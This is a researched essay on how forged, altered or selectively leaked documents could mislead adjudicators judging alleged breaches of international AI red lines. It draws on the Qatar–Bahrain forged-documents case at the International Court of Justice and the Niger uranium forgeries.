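# Forged and tampered leaks as false evidence of AI breaches

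## How false insider evidence could enter an AI breach dispute

An AI red line is a limit on the development, behaviour or use of artificial intelligence that states or companies have agreed never to cross, or that others are pressing them to accept. A breach allegation is a claim that a named state or company has crossed one. The adjudicator is the court, inspectorate, expert panel or group of states that must decide whether the claim is true. Much of the evidence an adjudicator would need is held by AI companies and government laboratories, so the case could depend heavily on leaked files and insider testimony. People can forge such files, alter them after a theft or invent a story about where they came from, and AI tools now write convincing internal documents at almost no cost.

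The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025, separates limits on how AI is used from limits on how it behaves. It illustrates the first with a ban on handing nuclear launch decisions to AI and the second with a ban on systems that replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, but it endorses no particular list. An adjudicator would need military orders and procedures to settle an allegation under the nuclear ban, and technical logs and a record of who approved what to settle one about self-improvement. Outsiders do not normally see either kind of evidence.

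### International rules in December 2026

No institution can make a finding, binding on all states, that someone crossed an AI red line. The *Global Call* asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, and with less than four weeks left they have not done so. The campaign's organisers acknowledge that there is "no single global authority for AI". They suggest a technical verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Scientists from several countries had earlier made a similar request in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came from a series of international dialogues on AI safety. The statement proposed an international audit of national rules, with access to global markets depending on the result.

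One binding treaty exists, but it is not yet in force. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Two years later, the treaty had 21 signatures, including those of the United States, Japan and Canada, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). China has not signed. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by Council of Europe members. In late October, the Dutch government's treaty database listed only one, by the European Union (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*).

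Even if it were in force, the Council of Europe's convention would not cover most of the likely disputes. It excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A secret training run would usually fall under one of these exceptions. Each party also assesses for itself whether a use calls for a moratorium or a ban.

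European Union law has more force within its own territory. The EU AI Act bans some uses, and its rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, making Brussels the world's top AI regulator, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The European Commission can demand documents from a developer and fine it, but it cannot rule that the United States or China broke a promise to the other.

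China and the US have promised each other little on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 20 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on human involvement in military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Bessent describing the limit in two ways: humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and no "major military operation" should start without a human. A single drone choosing its own target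 might breach the first version but not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The newest proposal is British. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the forum of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, set out four guardrails:

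- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail comes closest to a power to find a breach, but the announcement doesn't name a body to hold that power. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Britain will pursue the agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) notes that the plan needs the support of the United States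 and China. Getting it will be difficult, since Trump opposed global AI rules at the Shenzhen summit on 19 November, though Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The older institutions would be little help. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can hear a case only when both sides accept its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. Either could also veto a UN Security Council resolution. A breach allegation made in the next year or so would therefore probably be judged by an improvised body, such as a group of allied governments or a panel they appoint, with no rules of evidence agreed beforehand.

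### Why the case would lean on insiders

A training run is harder to detect from outside than a nuclear test, which seismometers in other countries can record. Outsiders can photograph the building where the chips are running, estimate its power use and track chip purchases, but they cannot determine from this what the chips are computing, and a forbidden run may draw the same power as a permitted one. Internal use of a finished model is even harder to see. A company can let a model direct the development of its successor without releasing any product, and the only evidence may be access logs, approval forms and chat messages.

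People who design verification schemes for AI have planned around this difficulty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, acknowledges that states may struggle to detect secret efforts to build superintelligence, even using their intelligence services. It also relies on whistleblowers to report, for instance, prohibited research or chips diverted from monitoring. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure channels, some anonymous, for reporting hidden AI projects.

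Insider evidence may also be available sooner than the alternatives. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI staff as highly feasible within a year. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes technical methods of varying maturity that need further research and testing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are more confident that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. If they are right, an adjudicator could one day compare a leaked log with an audited record of the same training run, but such a record usually does not exist today.

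Arrangements that encourage true reports can also encourage false ones. An anonymous channel protects an engineer from retaliation, but it also prevents the adjudicator from confirming that the engineer exists. The draft treaty's commentary raises the possibility of paying legitimate whistleblowers, along with the concern that this may look like paying citizens to defect. Payment would also give people a reason to fabricate reports.

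The document that decides a case could reach the adjudicator from the accused party's main rival, through an intelligence service that will not explain how it got it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that spying may work without the suspected state's cooperation, and that states with weak intelligence services could rely on stronger ones. The draft treaty's monitoring body would also rely primarily on member states for key intelligence.

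### What an adjudicator needs to ask of a document

Some leaks come from employees and others from hackers. In a hack-and-leak operation, attackers steal private files and publish them to damage someone. In the Macron Leaks of 2017, for example, stolen campaign emails appeared online just before France elected a president.

Provenance is the history of where a document came from and who has held it. For example, a training log might go from a company server to an engineer's memory stick, and then to a journalist. A chain of custody is a record of everyone who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it, such as a log that inspectors sign each time they open or copy a seized laptop. Every document has a provenance, even if nobody knows it, but a chain of custody exists only if someone keeps one, and leakers rarely do.

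A file's metadata record its author, software and dates. If a memo is dated 3 March but its metadata give a creation date in June, the adjudicator has reason to ask whoever supplied it why the dates differ. The explanation may be innocent, since copying or converting a file can change its dates. Matching dates don't prove that a memo is genuine either, because a careful forger can set the computer's clock back before typing.

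A document is authentic if it is what it purports to be, including its stated author and date, and accurate if what it says is true. An engineer's real email reporting that a model copied itself out of the company's network is authentic even if the engineer misread the log and the model did not. A finding of breach requires accurate evidence, but forensic examination mostly helps establish authenticity. A party that proves a document authentic may be tempted to argue as if it had also proved the document accurate.

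### Five ways a leak can mislead

Suppose a leaked memo appears to show that an AI company started a training run above an agreed limit on computing power and hid it from inspectors. The simplest possibility is that someone outside the company forged the whole memo. The forger may get details wrong, such as project names or who was on leave that week, and the company's records can expose these mistakes. But the accused company holds those records and has its own reasons to find mistakes.

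In another case, the company did write the memo, but the original reported a run at 80 per cent of the limit and someone changed the figure to 130. An altered document is harder to detect because almost everything around the false figure is real, including the names, the style and the surrounding emails. Each detail that investigators confirm makes the figure more credible. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, uses the term "tainted leak" for a release that mixes genuine stolen files with altered or forged ones.

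A leaker can also mislead by publishing authentic documents selectively. Suppose a manager emails a proposal to exceed the limit on Monday, the chief executive refuses on Tuesday, and the leaker publishes only Monday's email. Examining that email will not reveal the deception, because it is authentic and unaltered. The adjudicator needs the rest of the correspondence, but even an innocent company may refuse to hand it over in order to protect trade secrets.

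A genuine document can also come with a false account of its origin. For example, an intelligence service might steal a memo and pass it on through an invented whistleblower at the company. Even if the memo is accurate, the cover story matters to an adjudicator because an employee and a rival state would choose to withhold or change different things, and because the invented employee can supply context that the memo lacks. A false origin can even reverse a document's meaning. For instance, a log from an emergency that a company simulated to test its staff looks like evidence of a real one if the leaker leaves out the word "exercise".

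Finally, the memo may be authentic and accurate, but the company calls it a fake. Guilty parties who make such denials benefit from what is called the liar's dividend, which grows as the public learns how easily AI produces forgeries. To outsiders, this denial looks just like an innocent company's denial of a forged memo.

A single release can combine several of these. For example, it might include a genuine document and an altered one, both selected from thousands and attributed to an invented whistleblower. Proof that one file is authentic is therefore only weak evidence that the others in the release are.

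### The two errors and their costs

An adjudicator who accepts a forgery punishes a party that kept its word. That party may face sanctions, or inspections that expose its trade secrets to competitors. The larger danger is how other states respond. Agreements to hold back on AI last only while each side believes the other is holding back too. The draft treaty's commentary treats intelligence as a way to dispel illusory incentives to defect, but a successful forgery creates such an incentive. A state that wrongly believes its rival is racing ahead may start to race, and so commit a real breach. If the forgery is later exposed, people will be more likely to doubt the next true allegation.

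An adjudicator who rejects a true leak lets the breach continue. How much harm this does depends on the red line. Harm from breaching a ban on deceptive chatbots builds up slowly and a later ruling can stop it, but breaching a ban on systems that nobody can shut down may leave no chance for a later ruling. The insider may lose a job or go to prison. Others who were thinking of coming forward will notice, which weakens the deterrent effect that the treaty's drafters expect from whistleblowing.

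Stricter standards of proof make it less likely that a false leak will be accepted, but more likely that a true one will be rejected. Let *p* be the probability that a leak is true, *F* the harm from accepting a false one and *L* the harm from rejecting a true one. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from accepting the leak and *pL* from rejecting it, so accepting it is better when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *L*). If missing a real breach would be three times as bad as acting on a forgery, the threshold is 25 per cent. If acting on a forgery would be four times as bad as missing a real breach, it is 80 per cent. The harms also depend on what acceptance leads to. A request for an inspection does modest harm to an innocent party and so needs only modest proof, while heavy sanctions need much more.

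Easy forgery changes *p* itself. Suppose a set of checks passes 90 per cent of genuine leaks and 10 per cent of forged ones. If genuine and forged leaks arrive in equal numbers, nine in ten of those that pass are genuine. If forgers send nine leaks for every genuine one, only half of those that pass are genuine, even though the checks have not changed.

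## Qatar's 82 disputed documents at the World Court, 1996 to 1999

In September 1996 Qatar gave the International Court of Justice 81 historical documents to support a claim against Bahrain. A year later Bahrain told the Court that all 81 were forgeries, and it later challenged one more. The documents were letters, maps and court rulings, some with dates in the 1860s. Qatar had supplied a large body of evidence from its own archive, outsiders knew almost nothing about where it came from, and much of the case seemed to depend on it. A batch of leaked AI files would pose much the same problem.

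### The dispute over the Hawar Islands

The Hawar Islands lie close to Qatar's west coast, but Bahrain has held them since the 1930s. Britain, which then protected both states, decided in 1939 that the islands belonged to Bahrain, and Qatar long contested the decision. The dispute almost became an armed conflict in 1986, according to Al Bawaba's *Qatar Vs Bahrain Land Dispute Enters Final Phase at World Court* (2000). It also mattered because the islands and some nearby rocks were potentially rich in oil and gas, according to Al Bawaba's *Qatar Opens Arguments in World Court Case against Bahrain* (2000). Bahrain also claimed Zubarah, a strip of coast on the Qatari mainland.

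Qatar brought the case to the International Court of Justice in July 1991. The two sides disputed its jurisdiction until February 1995, when the Court ruled that it could hear the case, according to its overview, *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain*. On 30 September 1996 each side filed a Memorial, its first full written argument on the substance of the case. The 81 documents were annexes to Qatar's Memorial.

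Qatar had to get around the 1939 decision, and the documents gave it several ways to do so. In a letter to the Court's president, the State of Bahrain (1997) sorted them by author and purpose. Seventeen were supposedly letters from Sir Charles Belgrave, the British adviser to Bahrain's ruler, and his staff. Qatar cited them to show that Belgrave had privately accepted Qatar's title while using bribery and threats to fabricate evidence for Bahrain. Nineteen were letters and maps from Ottoman officials, and fourteen were letters from rulers in the region, all treating the disputed territory as Qatar's. In four others, Bahrain's own rulers appeared to concede the islands.

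Bahrain counted 100 footnotes to these documents in Qatar's Memorial and called the documents almost the only basis for Qatar's claim to the Hawar Islands. Qatar denied this. The State of Qatar's *Interim Report on the Question of the Authenticity of the 82 Documents* (1998) gives an example of what Qatar considered exaggeration. Bahrain had sent the Court a copy of Qatar's pleadings in which it highlighted every passage it considered tainted, including references to British government records and a well-known gazetteer that nobody had challenged.

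One judge, Fortier, sided with Bahrain on this point. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Fortier* (2001), he wrote that all the "central elements" of Qatar's case had depended on the documents. Once Qatar gave them up, it argued instead from original title and from the islands' closeness to its coast. Fortier asked why Qatar had not put that argument in its Memorial, even as an alternative. Bahrain had appointed him as a judge, as a party may when no judge has its nationality, so his view was not neutral, but the pleadings do show the change of argument.

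### Bahrain's checks

Bahrain became suspicious because the documents were unfamiliar. Qatar had not used them in the proceedings of 1938 and 1939, in the next half-century or during Saudi mediation in the 1980s, and none of the historians Bahrain consulted had heard of them. All the documents came from the Diwan Amiri Archives, which belong to the office of Qatar's ruler, although in most cases neither the writer nor the recipient had ever lived in Qatar. Qatar later replied that it had attached two of them to a pleading in 1992 and that Bahrain had made no comment.

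Bahrain's researchers spent almost nine months searching twelve archives in seven countries: Bahrain, England, France, Germany, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They looked for the originals where such letters would normally end up, and for carbon copies, microfilm, entries in correspondence ledgers and mentions in other letters. They also contacted supposed authors or their families. By Bahrain's account, they found no trace of any of the documents. An official letter usually leaves several traces, held by different people or institutions, and a forger who can produce the letter can't easily insert an entry in a foreign government's ledger. Still, a failed search is weaker evidence of forgery than a contradiction, because archives sometimes lose records.

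The historians did find contradictions. Bahrain did not tell them at first that it suspected forgery, which made them less likely to see errors simply because they expected some. They reported problems of several kinds:

- **People.** Five letters were to or from someone who had died long before. In one, dated 1939, the writer had been dead for 17 years and the recipient for four. The supposed author of a 1937 letter from Belgrave's office would have been ten years old. He was still alive, denied writing it and said he had joined the office in 1955, which its records confirmed.
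- **Offices.** Twelve documents were to or from the "Vali of Hasa". A vali governed an Ottoman province, and Hasa was not one. British officials sometimes used the title by mistake, which Bahrain thought might have misled the forger, but an Ottoman official would no more have done so than an American would write to the "Governor of San Francisco". Another letter addressed a vali of Basra in 1870, five years before Basra had one.
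- **Language.** Fourteen documents from one senior Ottoman official to another were in Arabic, not Ottoman Turkish. Supposed agreements with Western powers were also in Arabic, though the empire's diplomatic language was French.
- **Courts.** Two rulings on land sales carried the names of Bahraini judges who do not appear in the country's judicial records.

Ten documents had seals dated 10 to 30 years later than the documents themselves. One seal appeared on five unrelated papers spanning more than 60 years, under different people's names. Twenty-six documents carried a stamp of Belgrave's signature that matched none of the three stamps he had used in his 30-year career. The College of Arms in London, which keeps the official record of English heraldry, confirmed that nine documents dated between 1867 and 1945 bore royal arms designed for Elizabeth II in 1956. One paper dated 1867 carried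 a Royal Air Force pilot's badge, though Britain did not create the air force until 1918.

Peter Tytell, an American document examiner working for Bahrain, made another of these findings by chance. He saw boxed sealing kits in a gift shop window in The Hague, and their floral designs looked like those on some of the Ottoman papers. He bought the kits, made impressions in wax and ink, and found they matched. The English manufacturer, Stuart Houghton Limited, told him the designs were its own and none had been on sale before late 1982. Its managers later said the company marketed the collection from 1990 to 1991. Bahrain said these seals had been used on eight documents, all bearing nineteenth-century dates.

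The paper, by contrast, was often old. Bahrain's three forensic examiners argued that the forger had collected used sheets, such as Ottoman forms and blank leaves from books, to make the documents look old. The torn edges of letters dated 1870 and 1873 fitted together, and a line of Ottoman Turkish ran across both backs. It came from a promotion certificate for an official in a military telegraph office. Two letters from supposedly different senders, dated 1870 and 1934, had matching irregular edges, so somebody had cut both at the same time. On one document, red ink had soaked into the torn edge, so the writer had added those lines after the tear.

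Bahrain's evidence on ink was less complete. Tytell thought a note on the back of a 1940 letter was in ballpoint, which was not generally available until after the Second World War. But Qatar's archive had pasted a backing sheet over the note and sealed the document in plastic, so he could only propose a test. The examiners also compared the papers' handwriting, signatures, seals and layout with those of genuine papers by the same authors, where they could find them. They said these comparisons discredited more than half of the 81. They also saw signs that a writer had disguised his hand throughout, and thought it highly likely that everything came from one source. This last conclusion depended more on the examiners' judgment than the findings about the dates on the seals did, and Qatar's experts disputed it.

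### Qatar's reply

Qatar answered in its report of September 1998 that it had acquired the documents between 1989 and 1993 from 15 sellers and donors in nine countries, counting Dubai and Sharjah separately. Four donors had given 18 of them, and Qatar had bought the rest. Qatar said it had not produced the documents in 1939 because it did not own them then. Before 1949 it had no separate official archive beyond its ruler's personal papers, and in 1961 a British official described the government's archives as "very incomplete" and mentioned a man suspected of taking many of them. Qatar said it had therefore set out to collect documents about its own history and had acquired several hundred from all over the world.

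The explanation is plausible, but it makes the documents' presence in a state archive almost worthless as evidence of where they came from. They had been there for seven years at most when Qatar filed its Memorial. Each had come from a dealer or a donor, and Qatar did not describe its history before that. Qatar gave the number of its sources but not their names or which documents each had supplied. The number is weaker evidence of authenticity than it seems, because one workshop can sell forgeries through many dealers. If Qatar had matched documents to sellers, the Court could have asked how two halves of the same torn sheet had come onto the market.

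Qatar also said it had taken precautions. In the early 1990s it sent a sample of its collection to Walter Koch, a forensic expert in Germany, who used non-destructive tests to check whether the paper and ink matched the documents' dates. He found nothing to cast doubt on the documents. After Bahrain's challenge, Qatar commissioned four more reports, which did not agree with one another.

| Qatar's experts | What they examined | Conclusion |
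|---|---|---|
| Walter Koch, early 1990s | A sample, with certificates for six of the disputed documents | No sign that paper or ink was false |
| Abdul Karim Younis Al-Tarawneh and Abdul-Hamid Naji Irshaid | 75 originals | All authentic, by 57 different writers |
| David Crown and Brian Carney | 75 originals and four photocopies | 77 of the 79 had faults or flaws |
| Mehdi Ilhan and Zekeriya Kursun, historians | 27 Ottoman documents | None was an official Ottoman document, but they could be drafts, copies or translations |
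| International Boundaries Research Unit, Durham University | The documents' historical context | The great majority fitted it, and only one caused a problem |

Al-Tarawneh and Irshaid accused Bahrain's experts of misrepresenting the evidence. They found no disguised handwriting or alterations, and they judged the vocabulary and paper right for the period. Crown and Carney disputed a few of Bahrain's points but accepted most of the case. They considered some of the ink too modern and, though they accepted that the paper was old, objected to recent cuts and to sheets that unconnected people had apparently shared. Where a doubtful document and an otherwise acceptable one carried the same stamp, they treated the second as contaminated. Qatar said it was surprised and that Crown and Carney may have been "too categorical". Crown and Carney's report deserves more weight than any of the others because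 Qatar had chosen them and had every reason to hope for a different answer.

Qatar's other experts did weaken parts of Bahrain's case. The Turkish historians said that Ottoman officials could write in Arabic when the writer or recipient was an Arab. They also said that the Baghdad and Basra archives had suffered losses in the First World War. The catalogues of the main Ottoman archive in Istanbul, they added, covered only a third of its holdings, so a failed search there meant little. The Durham researchers found that Bahrain's main historian had been wrong to deny a long-running dispute between Qatar and Abu Dhabi over Khor al-Udayd. They also rejected the charge that references to oil were anachronistic, since oil had attracted considerable interest in Bahrain from 1925. Qatar noted that the text of one disputed document was almost identical to a petition Bahrain had filed earlier in the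 case.

None of this shows that the documents were authentic. Qatar had asked its historians only whether the contents fitted what was already known, and a forger who had read the same history would produce contents that fitted. The forger could also have matched the petition by copying a genuine text. Qatar's theory that the Ottoman papers were drafts or copies would explain their informality, but it is odd for so many drafts or copies to carry seals. Two sets of Qatar's experts said that a shortage of paper could lead people to reuse sheets, but that would not explain why a Bahraini ruler, two judges and an island resident all used pieces of the same sheet. Qatar suggested that sellers had added false seals to genuine papers to raise the price. That could account for the modern stamps, but not for letters addressed to people who were already dead. The main text of Qatar's report does not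 explain those letters or the ten-year-old author.

### Why old paper and ink did not settle the question

Koch's certificates covered six of the documents, and he found the paper and ink of all six satisfactory. According to Bahrain's findings, two of the six carried the arms of Elizabeth II, and one of those two was a ruling by a judge who had never existed. A third, supposedly a formal agreement between Britain and the Ottoman Empire, carried a souvenir seal from a village celebration in Anatolia. Koch had noted the number and type of seals, but his conclusion concerned the age and genuineness of the materials. Qatar seems to have read it as a conclusion about the documents themselves.

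Testing the paper can show that a document is too new for its date, but not when somebody wrote on the sheet, and people who forge old letters know to use old sheets. Suppose that 95 per cent of genuine letters pass a test of paper and ink, and that 80 per cent of forgeries on old paper pass too. A pass then multiplies the odds that a letter is genuine by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2, so it is very weak evidence. Now suppose that clerks mistakenly date one genuine letter in a thousand after the recipient's death, while five forgeries in a hundred contain that mistake. Finding it divides the odds that the letter is genuine by 50.

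Anyone could also confirm errors of fact by checking when the Royal Air Force began or when a man died, using records that neither Qatar nor Bahrain had created for the case, so the judges did not have to decide whose handwriting expert was better. These checks did not require the original document. The letter from the supposed ten-year-old was one of six whose originals Qatar could never find, and Bahrain refuted it using a photocopy and a living witness.

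Physical examination still mattered a great deal. Tytell (2006), in *The Forensic Document Examinations in the Case Concerning Maritime Delimitation*, credits Qatar's withdrawal largely to the forensic examiners on both sides, though many of their strongest findings were facts about dates, such as when a company first sold a seal. Only some of the 81 documents contained a plain impossibility, but a shared stamp or torn sheet linked others to one that did, which cast doubt on them too. This evidence was limited, and Qatar was right that a stamp added later would not make the text beneath it false.

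### The originals, the delays and two orders

Bahrain could find wrong titles and correspondents who were already dead in the copies attached to Qatar's Memorial, but it needed the originals to examine torn edges, wax and ink. On 29 May 1997 it asked Qatar to deliver them to The Hague by 1 July. According to Bahrain, Qatar replied in a series of letters, setting conditions, proposing a meeting and asking what Bahrain meant by "examine". In mid-July the Court's registrar passed on the vice-president's view that Qatar should produce the documents as soon as it conveniently could. Seventy-four arrived on 29 August, and a 75th followed in September. Bahrain's experts started work on 1 September, and Bahrain sent the Court its accusation on 25 September.

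This access changed the case more than anything else. Bahrain said that the examination turned its conviction into "absolute certainty". Qatar agreed to leave the documents at the Court, so its experts later examined the same sheets as Bahrain's. When Crown and Carney then found faults in nearly all of them, Qatar could not blame the disagreement on different copies. Bahrain's examiners still had to work through plastic covers and could not take samples. An adjudicator in an AI breach case would have similar reasons to hold the original files and let both sides test them.

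Qatar at first defended the documents. In October 1997 it told the Court that it had satisfied itself beforehand that there was no reason to doubt them, and it called the accusation a challenge to its good faith. Bahrain pointed out that this fell short of saying they were authentic. At the end of the month Qatar filed 75 replacement annexes with revised translations, and Bahrain answered that translation was not the problem. In its next pleading, filed in December, Qatar still relied on the documents and introduced the 82nd, a sheet with two maps dated 1876 and 1883, though Bahrain said one of its seals contained the date 1926.

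The two sides also disagreed about how the Court should proceed. Bahrain wanted separate hearings on the documents in late 1998, before the judges considered the territory, and offered to pay for an independent expert commission if necessary. It feared the two sides would otherwise exchange pleadings about different bodies of evidence, with translation costs and delay at every stage. Qatar thought the issue was part of the main case and that separate hearings would prolong it. It also wanted about a year to respond, as long as Bahrain had taken to prepare its accusation. By Bahrain's account, Qatar proposed to file an interim report in September 1998 and a final one with its next pleading in March 1999.

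The Court adopted Qatar's two steps and dates but set demanding terms for the first. Its order of 30 March 1998, as quoted in the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1999), gave Qatar six months to report, as comprehensively and specifically as possible, on the authenticity of "each of the documents". Qatar then had to state a definitive position in its next pleading, due in March 1999. On 30 September 1998, the last day allowed for the report, Qatar filed the conflicting expert reports and announced that it would disregard all 82 documents, so that the Court could deal with the merits "without further procedural complications".

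In the letters that followed, Bahrain treated the announcement as an abandonment of the documents in the face of proof, and complained that Qatar had not apologised. In December Qatar expressed regret for the situation and for the inconvenience to Bahrain and the Court, and said it would never have submitted the documents if it had doubted them. In February 1999 it refused to accept the word "forged" and said it would not comment further on their authenticity. On 17 February 1999, two years and four months after Qatar filed the documents, the Court placed Qatar's decision on record and ruled that the remaining pleadings would not rely on them.

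### What the Court never decided

The International Court of Justice did not find that any document was forged, either in its 1999 order or in its 2001 judgment, *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain*. In the judgment, the judges set out the exchange of letters but did not decide who had made the documents, or whether Qatar had known or should have known that something was wrong. Bahrain's position on Qatar's role shifted. In October 1997 it said that it had not alleged bad faith and did not need to prove that Qatar knew of any forgery. According to Qatar, Bahrain's pleading that December suggested that Qatar might have fabricated the documents itself, which Qatar called entirely false. By November 1998 Bahrain was saying that Qatar's conduct had been either deliberate or negligent.

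The evidence on whether anyone in Qatar commissioned the forgeries is thin. If the seals in the gift-shop kits first went on sale in 1990 or 1991, somebody stamped those eight papers no more than about three years before Qatar acquired them. That would fit either a dealer supplying a rich and eager buyer who already had reason to want papers about the Hawar Islands, or a forger working to order for someone in Qatar. Tytell reported that the 82 were part of a larger group of similar fakes, of unknown size. This perhaps favours a commercial workshop but does not exclude a commission from one client.

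Fortier thought that the Court had failed in its duty. He wrote that the documents had "polluted" Qatar's whole case and that some of them still surfaced in its later arguments, and he wanted the judges to do more than narrate the correspondence. *Fraudulent Evidence Before Public International Tribunals*, by Reisman and Skinner, has a chapter on the case subtitled "massive forgeries". Michael Reisman had been one of Bahrain's lawyers. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the two wish that adjudicators would not sidestep inconvenient discoveries of fraud. The Court's restraint had some merit, because after the withdrawal the judges did not need to know who had forged what in order to draw a boundary, and finding out would have meant a second trial. But it also meant that Qatar could put 82 bad documents before the Court, defend them for a year and give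 them up without any legal penalty.

The withdrawal also left the territorial question open. In 2001 the Court awarded the Hawar Islands to Bahrain because it held that the 1939 British decision was binding on both states, and it awarded Zubarah to Qatar. The judges divided twelve to five over the islands. Three of the five dissenters would have given them to Qatar, partly because of maps and other historical documents (*Joint dissenting opinion of Judges Bedjaoui, Ranjeva and Koroma*). A claim can have respectable evidence even when someone has also forged evidence for it, and Qatar might have been better off without the forgeries.

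The disputed documents were still being held against Qatar in 2019, when the United Arab Emirates faced it before the same court. The Emirates accused Qatar of fabricating evidence and cited the Bahrain case as an earlier example, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE seeks ICJ's order to stop Qatar from escalating crisis* (2019).

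## The forged Niger uranium letters, 2002 to 2003

On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the UN Security Council that documents about a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were "not authentic". In the same statement, published as the IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* (2003), he called the allegations based on them unfounded. The United States had cited the supposed deal as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding a banned nuclear weapons programme, and it invaded Iraq less than two weeks after the statement.

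Hardly anyone who repeated the Niger story had read the letters, whereas Qatar and Bahrain could both examine their disputed papers and argued about the contents. Officials knew the letters from summaries that intelligence services had been passing to one another for a year before the letters reached Washington.

### How the letters reached Washington

The story grew around a real visit to Niger in February 1999 by Wissam al-Zahawie, Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican. Iraq later said he had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. But uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports, and Iraq had bought some there in the late 1970s, so intelligence services had reason to suspect he was seeking uranium.

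Rocco Martino, a former Italian policeman who traded in information, sold the letters. IRmep's *The Niger Uranium Forgeries*, a collection of released FBI files with a background note by an American advocacy institute, gives an account taken from a book on the affair. In 2000 an officer of SISMI, then Italy's military intelligence service, allegedly put Martino in touch with a SISMI agent inside Niger's embassy in Rome, who began passing him documents. By the summer of 2001 Martino had a dossier, and its main document was a letter dated 27 July 2000 from Niger's president to Iraq's about an agreement to supply 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore. Several versions circulated in Europe at prices of up to 100,000 euros, and in some of them someone had corrected the most obvious errors by hand.

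SISMI, the Italian military intelligence service, sent the CIA three reports about the alleged uranium deal long before the CIA received the documents themselves. The first, on 15 October 2001, contained little detail. The second, on 5 February 2002, offered what was supposedly the "verbatim text" of the agreement, and the third followed on 25 March. SISMI did not explain how it had got the information.

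In October 2002 Martino offered the papers to Elisabetta Burba, a journalist at the Italian magazine Panorama, for 15,000 euros. Her editor suggested asking the US embassy in Rome to authenticate them, and on 9 October she took 17 pages there. The embassy faxed copies to the State Department on 15 October without analysing them. Burba could not confirm the story and did not write about it until July 2003, when she called it a hoax.

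### The errors and how long they took to find

The letters contained mistakes that anyone with a calendar and a list of Niger's ministers could have found:

- A letter dated 10 October 2000 carried the signature of a foreign minister, Allele Elhadj Habibou, who had left office about 11 years earlier. A stamp showed that it had arrived on 28 September, 12 days before it was written.
- A letter dated 30 July 1999 referred to agreements that were not made until 2000.
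- One document mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.
- The agreement cited Niger's constitution of 1965, although the country had adopted a new one in 1999.

The forger had also misspelled words, given officials the wrong titles and named government agencies that no longer existed. The Independent, whose reporter showed the papers to officials in Niger in 2003, described mixed-up letterheads and signatures that looked forged. As with Qatar's documents, factual errors were the most useful evidence.

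The United States gave the IAEA electronic copies of the letters on 4 February 2003. According to IRmep, the agency's staff found within hours, by searching the internet, that the letters were fraudulent. They then spent about four weeks confirming the finding. They compared the form, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, questioned Niger and Iraq, and consulted outside experts, who agreed with the finding. On 3 March they gave their analysis to the US mission in Vienna.

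The IAEA asked Iraq to list its meetings with officials from Niger, and Iraq replied on 7 February without having seen any details from the letters. It described al-Zahawie's trip and supplied extracts from his travel report. Iraq could still have lied, but it could not tailor its answer to the forgery's weak points, which makes this precaution worth copying. The inspectors then interviewed al-Zahawie, whose account matched Iraq's.

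The CIA had held the Italian reports for over a year without finding these errors, partly because the reports did not contain most of them. The three reports correctly described two former senior officials but gave the wrong posts for two of the five more junior people they named. The only wrong date was the Wednesday that should have been a Friday. Either the summaries left out the other mistakes or somebody corrected them before the reports reached the CIA. In February 2002 the US embassy in Niger noted that the names closely matched those of real officials and recommended "another hard look" at the country's uranium sales. The summaries were more convincing than the letters because they left out the stamps, signatures and letterheads and kept the plausible part.

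### One source counted several times

Circular reporting happens when a claim from one source reaches an analyst by several routes and the analyst treats each report as independent confirmation. This can happen without anyone lying, because intelligence services hide their sources from one another and two of them can pass on the same forgery without knowing they share a source.

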